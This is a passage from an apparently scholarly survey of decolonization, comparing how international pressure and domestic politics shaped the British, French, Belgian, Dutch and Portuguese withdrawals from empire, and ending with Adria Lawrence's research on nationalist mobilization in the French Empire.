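Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg relate that in 1948 State Department analysts looked for evidence that Moscow was directing events in Southeast Asia and found it almost everywhere except Vietnam. This finding did not change American policy. In February 1950, soon after the communist victory in China, the United States recognized a Vietnamese state that France had created under the former emperor Bao Dai. It began sending military aid that spring and sent much more after the Korean War broke out in June. By 1954, it was paying more than three-quarters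 of the cost of the French war, by the usual estimate.

France could not easily have fought at that scale on its own. In terms of the invented accounts earlier, the United States was subsidizing the cost of repression, so France could stay after it would otherwise have left. The American preference for independence did affect the form of French rule. Washington wanted to be able to say that it was defending a Vietnamese government, so the French conceded one on paper but kept control of the war.

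Communism may not fully explain why the United States treated Indonesia and Vietnam differently. France mattered more than the Netherlands to American plans for Europe, and French ministers could use this as leverage. From 1950 the Americans wanted to rearm West Germany, and the plan for doing so, a joint European army, needed the French parliament's approval. While the vote was pending, American officials were reluctant to press France too hard over Indochina. The French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954, a month after France had agreed at Geneva to leave northern Vietnam. The United States then replaced France as the south's patron.

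### Suez and the pound

At Suez, an American threat worked within weeks. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which then attacked on the pretext of separating the two sides. France also had a colonial motive, since Nasser was helping the rebels in Algeria.

Britain was vulnerable because foreigners held pounds as a reserve currency and could sell them. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank of England bought pounds with its gold and dollars to keep the rate at $2.80. The Bank believed that the markets would expect a devaluation and sell pounds faster if these reserves fell below $2 billion. Britain had a trade surplus, so this was a crisis of confidence more than of solvency.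 The International Monetary Fund could have lent Britain enough to restore confidence, but a large loan needed American support.

The Spectator (1996) reports that on 30 October, before British forces went in, the Chancellor, Harold Macmillan, told the cabinet that it could not afford to alienate the Americans more than was "absolutely necessary". He still supported the attack.

On 6 November the cabinet accepted a ceasefire. According to Macmillan's memoirs and his authorized biography, he had told his colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million, or $280 million, of its reserves in a week. Kunz (1990) found that the real loss was $85 million. She also found no sign of the heavy selling in New York that he described, which began about two weeks later. He was correct in saying that the Americans would block an IMF loan until Britain accepted the ceasefire. Kunz thinks he misled the cabinet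 deliberately, but the correct figure didn't reach him until the day after the meeting, so the documents don't quite prove that he lied.

The Soviet Union had threatened Britain and France with rockets the day before the ceasefire. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that the run on the pound was the greater danger. Since ministers believed a false figure, their decision is evidence of what they feared, and only indirect evidence of how much financial damage the Americans had done by then.

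Macmillan expected American help after the ceasefire but did not get it, because President Eisenhower's government wanted the troops out of Egypt altogether. By then the run on sterling was real, and on 22 November Macmillan sent the US Treasury Secretary, George Humphrey, a telegram arguing that an economic disaster would be a major victory for the communists (reproduced in the British National Archives' *Suez and the United States*). Humphrey replied that Britain would get support when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Macmillan would soon have to announce that November's losses had taken the reserves below $2 billion. The Spectator (1956) put the month's loss at $279 million, almost exactly the figure he had given the cabinet for a single week.

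On 3 December the British government announced that it would withdraw. The same day Humphrey, who had been saying that the IMF could not afford a large loan, proposed that Britain draw $561 million at once and have another $739 million on call. The timing leaves little doubt that he had been using the loan as leverage. France faced no comparable financial pressure, because its currency was not convertible, but it could not continue without the British.

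In November 1956, the UN General Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to withdraw the troops that had just crushed a revolution in Hungary. The Soviet government kept them there, and it did not need a loan from any of the governments that objected.

### How much Suez hastened the end elsewhere

Egypt was an independent state, so the withdrawal from Suez did not itself end any colonial rule. Several changes that people associate with the crisis came before it. Sudan, Morocco and Tunisia became independent in the first months of 1956, ministers agreed terms for Malaya's independence early in the year, and the British announced a date for the Gold Coast's independence in September.

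Macmillan replaced Eden in January 1957, but his audit of the colonies did not lead to a faster timetable, and the rush to independence in British Africa started only after the election of 1959. If Suez caused that rush, it took three years to do so. Suez more plausibly affected the kind of war Britain would consider fighting. After 1956 British ministers knew that they could not fight a large war against American wishes, and in 1957 they decided to end conscription, which took away the soldiers needed for a long colonial campaign. They also ended it to save money and because they were relying more on nuclear weapons.

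American policy after the crisis also counts against the idea that Washington was trying to drive Britain out. On 13 November 1956 Eisenhower said he was anxious to see "the constructive side" of what his government would do in the Middle East. He ordered papers to which US State Department historians trace the Eisenhower Doctrine of 1957, which offered governments in the region money and troops against communism. In July 1958 American marines landed in Lebanon and British paratroops in Jordan in coordinated operations. In the 1960s, when Britain wanted to save money by closing its bases east of Suez, American officials urged it to keep them and helped to support the pound. This is close to what Louis and Robinson describe. The Americans objected to an expedition that threatened to turn Arab and Asian governments against the West, but objected much less to British power that was useful to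 them.

### Colonies the Americans preferred to leave alone

American pressure delayed independence in British Guiana, on the coast of South America, even though Britain wanted to leave and the United States opposed colonialism. Voters chose Cheddi Jagan, a Marxist, as premier in 1961, and the British government was prepared to let him lead the colony to independence. President Kennedy opposed this because he feared a second Cuba. The CIA supported strikes against Jagan, and Kennedy pressed Macmillan to stay until someone else was in charge. Britain introduced proportional representation, Jagan lost office after the election of December 1964, and the colony became independent as Guyana in 1966.

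Portugal could bargain with access to an airfield. American military aircraft crossing the Atlantic refuelled at Lajes, in the Portuguese Azores, under an agreement that ran until the end of 1962. In March 1961, as war was starting in Angola, the Kennedy administration voted with the Soviet Union in the Security Council for a resolution against Portuguese policy there. António Salazar, the Portuguese dictator, was furious. American military chiefs, who were preparing for a possible war over Berlin, insisted they needed the base.

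Over the next two years the United States stopped supporting the stronger UN resolutions against Portugal. When the agreement on the Lajes air base ran out, Salazar did not renew it but let the Americans stay, which gave them a continuing reason not to annoy him. President Nixon's government got a new agreement in 1971 in return for a package of aid and credits. In October 1973, when Portugal was in its thirteenth year of war in Africa, most of America's European allies refused to help the United States fly weapons to Israel, and the aircraft went through Lajes.

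It is hard to say how much American tolerance prolonged Portuguese rule. Salazar had been willing to defy the Americans in 1961, and Portugal bore most of the cost of its wars itself, so American tolerance probably mattered less there than American money did in Indochina. Serious pressure might still have shortened the wars, but the United States never applied it. A revolution in Lisbon in 1974 led to the end of Portuguese rule.

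### Algeria's war abroad

The National Liberation Front, or FLN, began its revolt against French rule in Algeria on 1 November 1954 with a few hundred badly armed men. Its first proclamation listed making the conflict international among its aims. The historian Matthew Connelly argues that the FLN won by doing so. By 1959 the French army had beaten the FLN in most of the country, but in 1962 France granted Algeria independence and the FLN took power.

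*The End of Empire and the Transnational System* (Clancy-Smith, 2012), a review of Connelly's book, describes the paradoxes around which Connelly organizes it. France's bargaining position got worse as its military position improved, and by insisting more firmly that Algeria was an internal matter, the French made it more international. The French government wanted the United Nations to keep out because Algeria was legally part of France. But it had to ask its allies for votes at each session, and members ended up discussing Algeria every year as they argued over whether to discuss it. In September 1955 the General Assembly put the question on its agenda by 28 votes to 27, and the French delegation walked out.

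In January 1957 the FLN called an eight-day general strike in Algiers to coincide with a UN debate. French paratroopers broke the strike by force and then used systematic torture to destroy the FLN's bombing network in the city. The operation was a clear military success, but it also gave the FLN's representatives in New York something to tell journalists and turned a growing number of French people against the war.

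The French then built an electrified fence along the Tunisian border to keep out fighters and weapons. The fence worked, but the FLN still had bases in Tunisia. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft, many of them American-made, bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef on market day and killed about seventy people, including schoolchildren. Tunisia complained to the Security Council, and the United States and Britain offered to mediate. France had just received a large package of American and international loans, so it was in a poor position to refuse. Its prime minister, Félix Gaillard, accepted the mediators' proposals, and on 15 April the National Assembly voted him out for giving in to foreigners.

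For a month France had no proper government. On 13 May, as the Assembly prepared to vote on a new prime minister who seemed likely to negotiate, settlers in Algiers stormed the government building and army officers took charge of the revolt. Paratroopers from Algeria seized Corsica and planned to land near Paris. To avoid a coup, the Assembly voted Charles de Gaulle into office on 1 June, with powers to write a new constitution. The officers and settlers expected him to keep Algeria French.

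Irwin Wall, who worked in French and American archives, argues that Washington helped to bring de Gaulle to power and that de Gaulle meant to keep Algeria within a reorganized French union. In Wall's account, relations with Washington, NATO and the United Nations decided the outcome more than the fighting did. Connelly also finds de Gaulle less far-sighted than his admirers have claimed. De Gaulle's intentions are difficult to establish from statements such as "I have understood you", which he made to the settlers without saying what he had understood. But he announced a large programme of investment in Algeria in 1958 and let the army mount its biggest offensive of the war in 1959, which would be strange if he had already decided to leave.

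The FLN formed a provisional government in Cairo in September 1958, and most Arab states and China recognized it. That December, a General Assembly resolution recognizing Algeria's right to independence fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed, and the United States abstained instead of voting with France. De Gaulle offered the Algerians self-determination on 16 September 1959, with the next UN debate approaching. The timing suggests he had foreign opinion in mind, although he was also speaking at a moment of military strength, when an offer would look least like a surrender. In December 1960, during de Gaulle's last visit to Algeria, crowds of Muslims demonstrated in the cities with FLN flags in front of foreign reporters. The Assembly recognized Algeria's right to self-determination and independence a few days later. The negotiations took another fifteen months, and de Gaulle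 survived a revolt by four generals before Algeria became independent in July 1962.

The UN votes on Algeria had no direct force, since nobody proposed to send troops or impose sanctions on France. An account based on ideas alone would have to explain why a proud and well-armed government gave way to resolutions it had ignored for years. The FLN did not have enough leverage by itself either. It had lost the battle of Algiers, and by 1960 most of its army was stuck in Tunisia and Morocco. But its survival gave it one kind of material leverage, because France had to keep a huge army in Algeria as long as the rebellion might revive.

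The FLN's ideas gained most of their force from outsiders who had leverage. Tunisia and Morocco sheltered an army that could not survive at home. The United States could lend or refuse money, and vote or abstain. American officials had a selfish reason to distance themselves from France, because they feared that the new states of Asia and Africa would turn to the Soviet Union. But Algeria could only give those states a reason to do so if their leaders and people cared how France treated Algerians. American files record the officials' fear in detail, but historians need other sources to learn why Tunisians or Indonesians cared.

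In an interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2016), the historian Jeffrey Byrne likewise credits Algeria's independence to a combination of guerrilla war and diplomacy. Madagascar's 1947 rising suggests what could happen without the diplomacy. The United Nations then had few Asian and African members, no independent neighbour could give the rebels bases, and France met little foreign interference. The comparison is loose, because the Malagasy rebellion was also shorter and worse armed. Even so, the rebels had a grievance at least as strong as the Algerians', and almost nobody abroad could press France to address it.

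## Comparisons of politics in the colonizing countries

By 1960 Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal all faced the same two superpowers and an increasingly anticolonial United Nations. Britain gave up most of its African colonies within about five years. Belgium left the Congo eighteen months after first promising it independence. Portugal fought for thirteen years and kept its colonies longest. Shared conditions cannot explain why these countries left at different times, so some political scientists have looked instead at each country's government, parties and army.

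A historian who studies only France will find weak cabinets, a large settler population, a restless army and an expensive war together, and cannot tell which of them kept France in Algeria. Comparing France with a country that had settlers but strong cabinets might help. *The End of Empires* (Spruyt, 1997) recommended asking the same questions about each empire to see which causes recur. Spruyt explained that if empire had simply stopped being worthwhile, any sensible government would have noticed, and its domestic politics should have made little difference. If domestic politics is indispensable to the explanation, however, empires may have ended through a series of local accidents, unless similar changes happened in every metropole.

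### Vetoes and parties

Spruyt argues in *Ending Empire* (2005) that a fragmented political system gives hard-liners at home more chances to veto concessions, which makes it harder for a government to leave a colony and makes war more likely. A British prime minister with a majority in the Commons mainly needed the support of his cabinet and party. A French prime minister before 1958 depended on several parties, any of which could bring him down, and on officers who did not always obey. In the Netherlands, the transfer of sovereignty to Indonesia needed two-thirds of the votes in both houses of parliament. It passed the upper house in December 1949 by 34 to 15, with one or two votes to spare. The government had excluded western New Guinea from the transfer partly to win enough votes, and the Dutch stayed there until 1962, although the territory was worth very little to them.

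The hard-liners in this theory are settlers, officers and firms with protected markets, who gain from empire while others pay for it. In an earlier essay, Spruyt explains how such groups can trade support to form a coalition for keeping the empire, even if the country as a whole loses by it.

France itself is a problem for the theory, because the same divided parliament and fragile cabinets that could not give up Algeria gave up Morocco and Tunisia in March 1956. Algeria had nearly a million settlers and sent deputies to the National Assembly. Fragmented institutions seem to have mattered mostly where some group had enough at stake, and enough votes, to use them. Southern Rhodesia is also a problem, because even a strong cabinet in London could have stopped the white settlers there from declaring independence in 1965 only by invading. The settlers, who wanted to keep Africans from power,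 had governed themselves since 1923 and had their own armed forces.

Kahler (1984), in *Decolonization in Britain and France*, compares just two countries and puts more weight on parties. He argues that by the 1950s the colonies had no great economic importance to either country, so whether they kept them depended on politics. Empire entered domestic politics through party ideology, firms and interest groups, settlers and colonial subjects, and the state's soldiers and administrators. Kahler also looks at how sensitive different firms were to political change. For example, a planter cannot move his land, while a trading company may do well under a new government.

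Britain's Conservatives were the traditional party of empire, but Kahler thinks several things made it easier for them to give it up. They had moved towards the political centre well before they had to. Their leaders had great authority over the party, and the opponents of decolonization were divided and had no other party to join. British voters also cared less than French ones about national status. He argues that empire was a class issue in Britain and a national issue in France, which helps to explain why a Socialist prime minister, Guy Mollet, sent conscripts to Algeria in 1956. British ministers could usually assume that colonial officials would obey them, while the revolt in Algiers in May 1958 showed that French ministers could not.

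If Kahler is right, the Conservatives should have lost fewer people over Africa than the French right lost over Algeria, and they did. His explanation accounts less well for timing, because the Conservatives had been centrist and disciplined for years before their colonial policy suddenly sped up in 1959.

### Britain in Africa, 1959 to 1961

In January 1959 the Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, and the governors of East Africa provisionally expected Tanganyika to become independent in about 1970, and Uganda and Kenya in about 1975. All three were independent by the end of 1963. Macmillan's audit of the colonies had given no reason for such haste.

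On 3 March 1959 guards at Hola, a remote detention camp in Kenya, beat eleven prisoners to death while trying to make them work. The dead men were among the last of the tens of thousands whom the colonial government had detained during the Mau Mau rising. Officials first suggested that the men had died from drinking water out of a cart, but an inquest found they had died of their injuries.

On the same day, the governor of Nyasaland declared a state of emergency, banned the Nyasaland African Congress and arrested its leader, Hastings Banda. Security forces killed about fifty Africans. The British government said that Congress had been plotting to murder Europeans, and appointed a judge, Patrick Devlin, to investigate. Devlin did not believe in the murder plot and described Nyasaland as, for the time being, a police state. He reported a "deep and bitter division of opinion separating the Government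 from the people" (quoted in a British text of 1961 in IDS Mannheim's collection). But he also thought the governor had been right to act. The government's motion in the Commons on 28 July endorsed his finding that the emergency was justified and thanked the security forces (Hansard, 1959).

When Lennox-Boyd arranged to publish the papers on Hola and the Devlin report together, Labour's James Callaghan asked whether he was trying "to get all the bad news together in one day". Lennox-Boyd replied, according to Hansard, that it was pure coincidence. Enoch Powell, a Conservative, gave the most damaging speech in the debate on Hola, arguing that Britain could not have one standard of justice at home and a lower one in Africa. Powell was on the right of his party and unsympathetic to African nationalism, so his speech is good evidence that this norm had spread beyond the usual critics.

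The Conservatives still won the election of October 1959 with a majority of 100, as Kahler's account of an indifferent electorate would suggest. Hola did affect ministers. Iain Macleod, who replaced Lennox-Boyd after the election, later said that the killings had convinced him that Britain could not go on governing Africa by the old methods. He also said that he had deliberately speeded up independence because going more slowly would have led to terrible bloodshed. Macleod thus offered both a moral judgement and a prediction of violence, and there is no obvious way to tell which moved him more.

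Macleod acted quickly. At a conference in London in early 1960, he accepted that Africans would have a majority of the elected seats in Kenya's legislature. Banda was out of prison by April. Macleod told the Commons that month that he had gone to central Africa mainly to see whether Nyasaland could resume the constitutional progress that the emergency had interrupted (Hansard, 1960). Banda's party won Nyasaland's elections in 1961.

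Britain had already won its counter-insurgency in Kenya, which Percox (2001), in *Circumstances Short of Global War*, dates to 1952–6, when Macleod conceded majority rule, so no Kenyan army was forcing it out. But the British had learned that defeating a rising mostly from one people, the Kikuyu, could take four years, mass detention and more than ten thousand deaths, and they would soon have no conscripts. A minister could reasonably decide not to fight another such campaign. He might have decided differently if he could have counted on the camps staying secret or on nobody minding.

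Bogdanor (2012), in *Iain Macleod and Decolonisation*, credits Macleod with sparing Britain the traumas that France and Portugal experienced. Macleod did set the pace of decolonisation, but Macmillan had chosen him, and it did not slow after he left the Colonial Office in October 1961. Goldsworthy (1968) attributes the change less to one man than to fifteen years of rising nationalism and declining British power. He adds that ministers went ahead knowing many special interests would suffer.

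Those interests did resist. In February 1961 more than ninety Conservative MPs signed a motion criticising Macleod's plans for Northern Rhodesia, where Europeans ran the copper mines. That June the government altered the plans in the settlers' favour. Africans rioted, and Macleod's successor reversed the changes early in 1962. British hard-liners therefore gained a delay of less than a year, compared with several years for their French counterparts in Algeria.

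### Belgium and the Congo

In 1956 a Belgian professor, Jef Van Bilsen, alarmed many politicians in Brussels by proposing to emancipate the Congo over thirty years. The Congo became independent four years later. Tamamura (2022), in *Belgian Strategy on Granting the “Independence” of the Congo*, uses cabinet minutes and American diplomatic reports to trace what happened in between.

On 4 January 1959, the authorities in Léopoldville, the capital, suddenly banned a meeting of ABAKO, a party of the Kongo people, according to AfricaMuseum's *The Riots of 4 January 1959*. A crowd leaving a football match joined in the anger, and the riots lasted two days. The University of Central Arkansas' *Belgian Congo (1908-1960)* notes that most estimates of the dead range from 49 to 500. On 13 January, the king and the government promised the Congo independence but gave no date.

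An October 1959 article on South African History Online argued that the riots were "the sequel and not the cause" of Belgium's change of policy, which seems right about reform in general. In August 1958 Charles de Gaulle, speaking in Brazzaville, just across the river from Léopoldville, had offered independence to France's African territories. In October the Belgian foreign minister told the Americans that developments in French Africa were one reason for a new policy, and in December a government working group recommended faster reform. The riots may still have affected the wording of the promise, since the working group had avoided the word "independence" and the government used it nine days after the riots began.

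In August 1959 the colony's senior officials asked for a faster timetable because they feared the Congolese were losing patience. The cabinet refused, and the colonial minister, Maurice Van Hemelrijck, soon resigned. In October his successor, Auguste De Schryver, announced a plan under which Congolese assemblies would have up to four years to write a constitution. The cabinet intended Belgium to keep control of defence, foreign affairs and money for the time being. Meanwhile, people around Léopoldville were refusing to pay taxes, do compulsory labour, recognize the courts or even answer medical summonses. On 14 December the cabinet abandoned the four-year timetable and decided on independence in 1960.

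Force was not a promising alternative. The Belgian constitution barred the government from using metropolitan troops for colonial purposes. Ministers considered sending conscripts without their consent but dropped the idea. In March 1960 the head of the foreign ministry told Belgian diplomats that the country lacked the military means and public support for a war, and had seen what happened to France in Algeria.

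Most historians say that Belgium left the Congo because it was weak. Tamamura thinks weakness does not explain why ministers hardly bargained at the Brussels conference of January 1960. De Schryver had told an American consul that Belgium wanted the lasting friendship of the Congolese and did not want to be chased out as the Dutch had been from Indonesia. The ministers hoped to keep real control by being generous about the date of independence. One Belgian official told the American embassy that Belgium could concede words like "independence" and "sovereignty" at little loss in return for more important things.

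The conference did not go as planned. The 81 African delegates (the figure is from TIME's *Belgian Congo Fast Track*) agreed on a common front before it opened. They got Patrice Lumumba, the best-known nationalist, released from prison to attend, and settled on 30 June as the date for independence. When De Schryver tried to hold some powers back, a moderate Congolese delegate quoted the Belgian cabinet's minutes from October, which listed the powers it meant to keep. De Schryver gave way in February. Ministers then tried to keep much the same powers through a treaty of friendship, with Belgian bases, technical staff and ambassadors acting for the Congo abroad. The Congolese army kept its Belgian officers, and one minister hoped that its general would disobey any "destructive" orders from the new president.

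Tamamura makes a good case that the Belgians had a plan, and the minutes support it. But some of the evidence comes from Belgian officials explaining themselves to Americans, and they had a reason to describe the retreat as clever rather than forced. The tax refusals and boycotts also came before the new timetable, and without them Belgium would presumably have preferred its four-year one. The plan failed within days of independence. The Belgian general told disobedient soldiers that independence had changed nothing, the army mutinied, and Belgium sent in troops without the Congolese government's consent.

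Belgium, which is not one of Spruyt's main cases, fits his theory badly. It had a coalition government of Catholics and Liberals, and hard-liners in the cabinet blocked a faster timetable in September 1959, but they held out for only three months. The approximately 90,000 Belgians living in the Congo had no seats in parliament. More importantly, a fragmented system lets people block whatever needs a new decision. In France, by 1958, withdrawal needed one, whereas in Belgium staying would have required a new army and probably a change in the law, and opponents of war could veto both.

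### Portugal's three wars

Portugal was the poorest colonizing country and kept its colonies the longest. War began in Angola in 1961, in Portuguese Guinea in 1963 and in Mozambique in 1964. In April 1961 the defence minister and other senior officers, some of whom wanted reform in Africa, tried to remove António Salazar, the dictator since 1932. Salazar dismissed them, took over the defence ministry himself and sent troops to Angola.

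Ferraz (2021), in *The Financial Costs of the Portuguese Colonial War, 1961-1974*, estimates that the extraordinary spending most directly tied to the wars averaged 22 percent of state expenditure and 3.1 percent of GDP. France, a much richer country, had spent about the same share of GDP on its whole empire after 1946. Estimates that include Portugal's ordinary military budget put the armed forces' share of state spending at 40 percent or more. Timóteo (2020), in *Portuguese military procurement during the colonial war*, calculates that more than 820,000 men served in Portugal's three wars and that the country mobilized more men relative to its population than any other Western country except Israel. Military service could last four years, and many young men emigrated to avoid it.

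If governments left when empire became too expensive, Portugal should have left before Britain did. It was also trading more with Western Europe, so its colonies were becoming less important. A defender of the economic explanation can point out that Angola had oil, coffee and diamonds, and that the Portuguese economy grew quickly in these years. Ferraz finds that growth tended to be higher when extraordinary military spending was higher. The spending need not have caused the growth, but the correlation suggests that the wars were not ruining the country. But if Portugal could afford to fight until 1974, cost does not explain why it stopped then.

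International disapproval also did little to end Portuguese colonial rule. Portugal renamed its colonies "overseas provinces" in 1951, and after joining the United Nations it insisted that it had no colonies to report on. In 1961 it abolished the separate legal status of "natives". The norm against colonial rule thus changed Portugal's vocabulary and some of its laws, but Portugal went on fighting. Ideas can also keep an empire going, and the regime had its own. *Portugal* (MacQueen 2017) describes its doctrine of a single nation spread over several continents, along with "lusotropicalism", the belief that the Portuguese had a special gift for living among tropical peoples. These beliefs were convenient, but Salazar seems to have held them sincerely.

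Gomes and Afonso (2009), in *Guerra Colonial*, list the dictatorship first among the features that distinguished Portugal's war from other colonial wars. Opponents of Salazar and his successor, Marcelo Caetano, faced jail, exile or death, and censors controlled the press (Readly, *The bloodless end of the Salazar regime, fifty years on*, 2024). In December 1972 Portuguese troops killed nearly 400 people in and around the Mozambican village of Wiriyamu. *The Times* of London published the story in July 1973, which embarrassed Caetano during a visit to Britain, but Portuguese newspapers could not report it freely. Eleven deaths at Hola had led to an inquest and a parliamentary debate and had changed the mind of a future Colonial Secretary, whereas Portugal published no inquest into Wiriyamu and had no opposition able to force a debate.

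Even under censorship, hundreds of thousands of Portuguese families knew the war was long and dangerous because they had a son in Africa. But they could not vote the government out, and organizing against the war could mean prison. This is close to Spruyt's argument that closed regimes can spread the burden of empire over people who have no political voice. A long war did not depend on dictatorship alone, since France also fought for years with a free parliament. But in France, voters and newspapers that had turned against the Algerian war supported de Gaulle when he decided to negotiate. Caetano had no such support, and he had good reason to fear the generals and settlers if he tried to negotiate.

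### The officers' revolt

Portuguese censors could keep the war in Guinea out of the newspapers, but the captains fighting there saw it for themselves. By 1973 the guerrillas in Guinea had anti-aircraft missiles and the war in Mozambique was getting worse, though Angola was fairly quiet. That July the government tried to fill a shortage of officers by giving former conscripts a quick route to permanent commissions, which put some of them ahead of career captains. The captains began meeting to defend their seniority, and within months they were discussing how to overthrow the government.

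Portuguese military officers overthrew the regime on 25 April 1974, almost without bloodshed. Readly mentions high inflation and the oil crisis of 1973 among their grievances. The historian Kenneth Maxwell stresses their frustration with wars with no end in sight, and their wish to bring a largely conscript army home. *The Transition in Portugal* concludes that the regime was destroyed by the "bloated, disaffected, and demoralized" military establishment it had built to protect its empire.

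The new president, General António de Spínola, wanted a federation with the African territories and a slow transition. Many soldiers in Africa stopped fighting, which left him with nothing to bargain with, and he resigned in September. Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau that month, and Mozambique and Angola became independent in 1975. MacQueen doubts that "decolonization" is the right word if it implies a policy, because Lisbon had so little control over what happened.

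In Spruyt's theory, officers are among the people who block withdrawal. Officers in Algiers blocked it in 1958, but officers in Lisbon forced it. Which they do depends largely on whether soldiers think they are winning and on who has to go back for another tour. The African guerrillas wore out Portugal's junior officers, the only people in the country with the means to remove the government. The guerrillas were never strong enough to defeat Portugal everywhere, and they did not bankrupt it or persuade its voters.

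The dictatorship probably lengthened the wars by many years, since Portugal had left Africa within nineteen months of the regime's fall. The quick withdrawal is weaker evidence than it appears, because the army was by then unwilling to fight, whereas a democratic government that took power in 1961 would have had a willing army. Portugal's earlier republic, which the army overthrew in 1926, had also been keen on colonies.

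### Countries that watched one another

Comparisons of the suffering these withdrawals caused depend on the dates chosen. Belgium's withdrawal looks peaceful up to 30 June 1960 but disastrous a month later, and Britain's withdrawal from Kenya looks peaceful only if the account begins after Mau Mau. In a review of *The ends of European colonial empires*, Lengkeek makes a related complaint that the political scientist Crawford Young compared the Dutch, Belgian and Portuguese withdrawals as "disorderly" without making clear whether the disorder was the crisis in the metropole or the violence in the new states. Young argues that losing an empire hurts a small country more because the empire made it important. The Netherlands and Portugal fit this explanation fairly well. Belgium fits it less well, because it was also small and proud of its colony but agreed to leave in a month of meetings.

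The comparison also covers only five countries, which differed in wealth, size, constitution, number of settlers and control over their armies. Almost any pattern in the dates will match one of these differences.

The five countries are not separate tests, because the last years of their empires influenced one another, as Jerónimo and Pinto (2015) point out in *The Ends of European Colonial Empires*. De Schryver was thinking of Indonesia, and his colleagues of Algeria, when they decided against holding the Congo by force. If the French war helped persuade Belgium to leave, Belgium's quick exit is evidence about France as well as about Belgian coalitions, and a historian who treats it as independent evidence about Belgian institutions counts part of it twice. The Congo's independence then affected Portugal, because the movement that launched the rising in northern Angola in March 1961 had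 its base in Léopoldville. By that time Salazar could study the Dutch, French, British and Belgian withdrawals, and he concluded that any concession would lead to the loss of everything.

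## Studies of when colonized peoples demanded independence

Histories that start in London, Brussels or Lisbon usually take as given that colonial subjects wanted independence. The political scientist Adria Lawrence asked why they wanted it, and why they began to demand it in some places and years but not others. Her book *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* (2013) covers the French Empire, where people demanded many things besides independence.

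In late 1945 delegates in Paris began drafting a new French constitution. Ho Chi Minh had just declared Vietnam independent, and a new Independence Party was organizing demonstrations in Morocco. Leaders in Tunisia and Madagascar had asked for autonomy. But leaders in Martinique, Guadeloupe, French Guiana and Réunion wanted their colonies to become departments of France. Léopold Senghor, a deputy from Senegal, told his fellow Africans to "assimilate, do not be assimilated". In Algeria in May 1945, soldiers and settlers had killed about 6,000 Muslims, by the figure most French historians accept, after a nationalist demonstration in Sétif turned violent. Lawrence explains in her introduction, *The Politics of Nationalism in the French Empire*, that even after the killings Algerian leaders disagreed about whether to seek independence or reform.

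French officials did not anticipate nationalism. In November 1942, the month American troops landed in Morocco, administrators there reported that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever". Fourteen months later, crowds across the country were demanding independence. After the empire ended, its fall seemed inevitable. De Gaulle suggested in his memoirs that France had itself created the desire for self-rule by bringing its civilization to the colonies. Lawrence thinks such explanations are partly self-serving, because rulers who believe that people will resent any foreigner need not ask how they treated their subjects.

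She set out to explain nationalist mobilization, meaning people acting in public to demand a state of their own. She did not try to measure how many people privately believed in the nation or to explain why the empire ended.

### What counts as a nationalist protest

Lawrence began with French administrative and police reports on Morocco, intending to count nationalist protests and find out what had triggered them. She read 263 monthly reports covering almost the whole period from 1934, when France completed its conquest, to independence in 1956. She soon found she could not tell which protests to count as nationalist. In June 1936 thirty "nationalists" in Casablanca protested against a festival for a local saint, which they considered un-Islamic. The next month French and Moroccan workers went on strike for better conditions. In September 1937 more than 400 people in Meknes protested against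 a plan to divert river water to settlers. That November protesters in several towns demanded free speech and the right to form unions, but nobody mentioned independence.

Many historians call all of these protests nationalist because Moroccans were mostly on one side and the French on the other. Lawrence instead classified them by what the protesters asked for, and by that test the nationalist protests started in January 1944. Guerin (2015) partly supports her in *'Not a drop for the settlers'*. He connects the Meknes riots with rural economic decline and competition for natural resources, and argues that they did not simply reflect the nationalists' message.

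Because of how she defines nationalism, Lawrence sees it break out suddenly, while someone who counts every protest against the French will see it growing through the 1930s. Her rule can also miss people who hid their support for independence. In 71 of the 263 reports, she found the French jailing, exiling or attacking activists, so a Moroccan who wanted independence in 1937 had good reason to ask for a free press instead. She replies that nobody can verify private loyalties, and that she did not want to assign people views they had not expressed. This is reasonable, but it makes her record better evidence of what people demanded than of what they wanted.

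### Reformers whom France refused

Lawrence first claims that colonial subjects turned to independence when and where France refused them political equality. In 1945 most of France's African subjects were French nationals but not citizens. *Citizenship between Empire and Nation* (Cooper 2014) describes how they had no political rights, were subject to forced labour, and came under a separate system of justice that gave a local administrator arbitrary power. A Muslim could apply for citizenship only by accepting French civil law on marriage and inheritance, and few did.

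Reformers asked France to live up to its own principles. In Algeria they wanted citizenship without having to give up Islamic law. The left-wing government of 1936–38 considered granting citizenship to some Muslims, but settlers and their allies blocked the proposal. Ferhat Abbas, one of the best-known Algerian reformers, later became the first president of the FLN's provisional government.

In Morocco, reformers submitted a plan in 1934 that accepted the French protectorate and asked for a share in government. The French turned it down. In January 1944 the Independence Party issued a manifesto, which Lawrence quotes in her chapter *Nationalist Mobilization in Colonial Morocco*. The party complained that France governed for the benefit of its settlers, kept Moroccans out of government and denied them civil liberties. The reformers had made much the same complaints, but the party demanded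 independence. It also declared that Morocco had always been a free and sovereign state. In an earlier article, *Rethinking Moroccan nationalism, 1930–44* (Lawrence, 2012), Lawrence stresses that the new party, unlike the reformers, objected to foreign rule itself.

Lawrence then compared France's 35 overseas territories. France granted political rights in Martinique, Guadeloupe, French Guiana, Réunion, Polynesia, New Caledonia and parts of Senegal, and few people there called for independence. Where France refused these rights, reformers increasingly called for independence. In her chapter *Political Equality and Nationalist Opposition in the French Empire*, Lawrence disputes the view of many historians that the campaigns for equality were a precursor to nationalism. If that were right, she points out, the campaigns should have become nationalist everywhere, including where they succeeded.

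Senegal allows a comparison within a single colony. People from four old coastal towns, including Dakar, had voted since 1848, and a 1916 law confirmed their citizenship even though they kept Islamic family law. Most other Senegalese were subjects. When France gave women the vote at the end of the Second World War, it excluded the women citizens of these towns. Mass protests followed at once, according to the American Historical Association. The protesters wanted the same vote as other Frenchwomen, not independence.

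### The occupied colonies

*Empire Disrupted* (Lawrence 2013) argues that the French rejected reform because they felt secure and had little reason to doubt that they could go on policing their critics. Refusing equality did not by itself bring nationalists into the streets. Lawrence also argues that mass protest for independence needed a break in French control, which could come from a foreign invasion or from France's own decision to hand over power.

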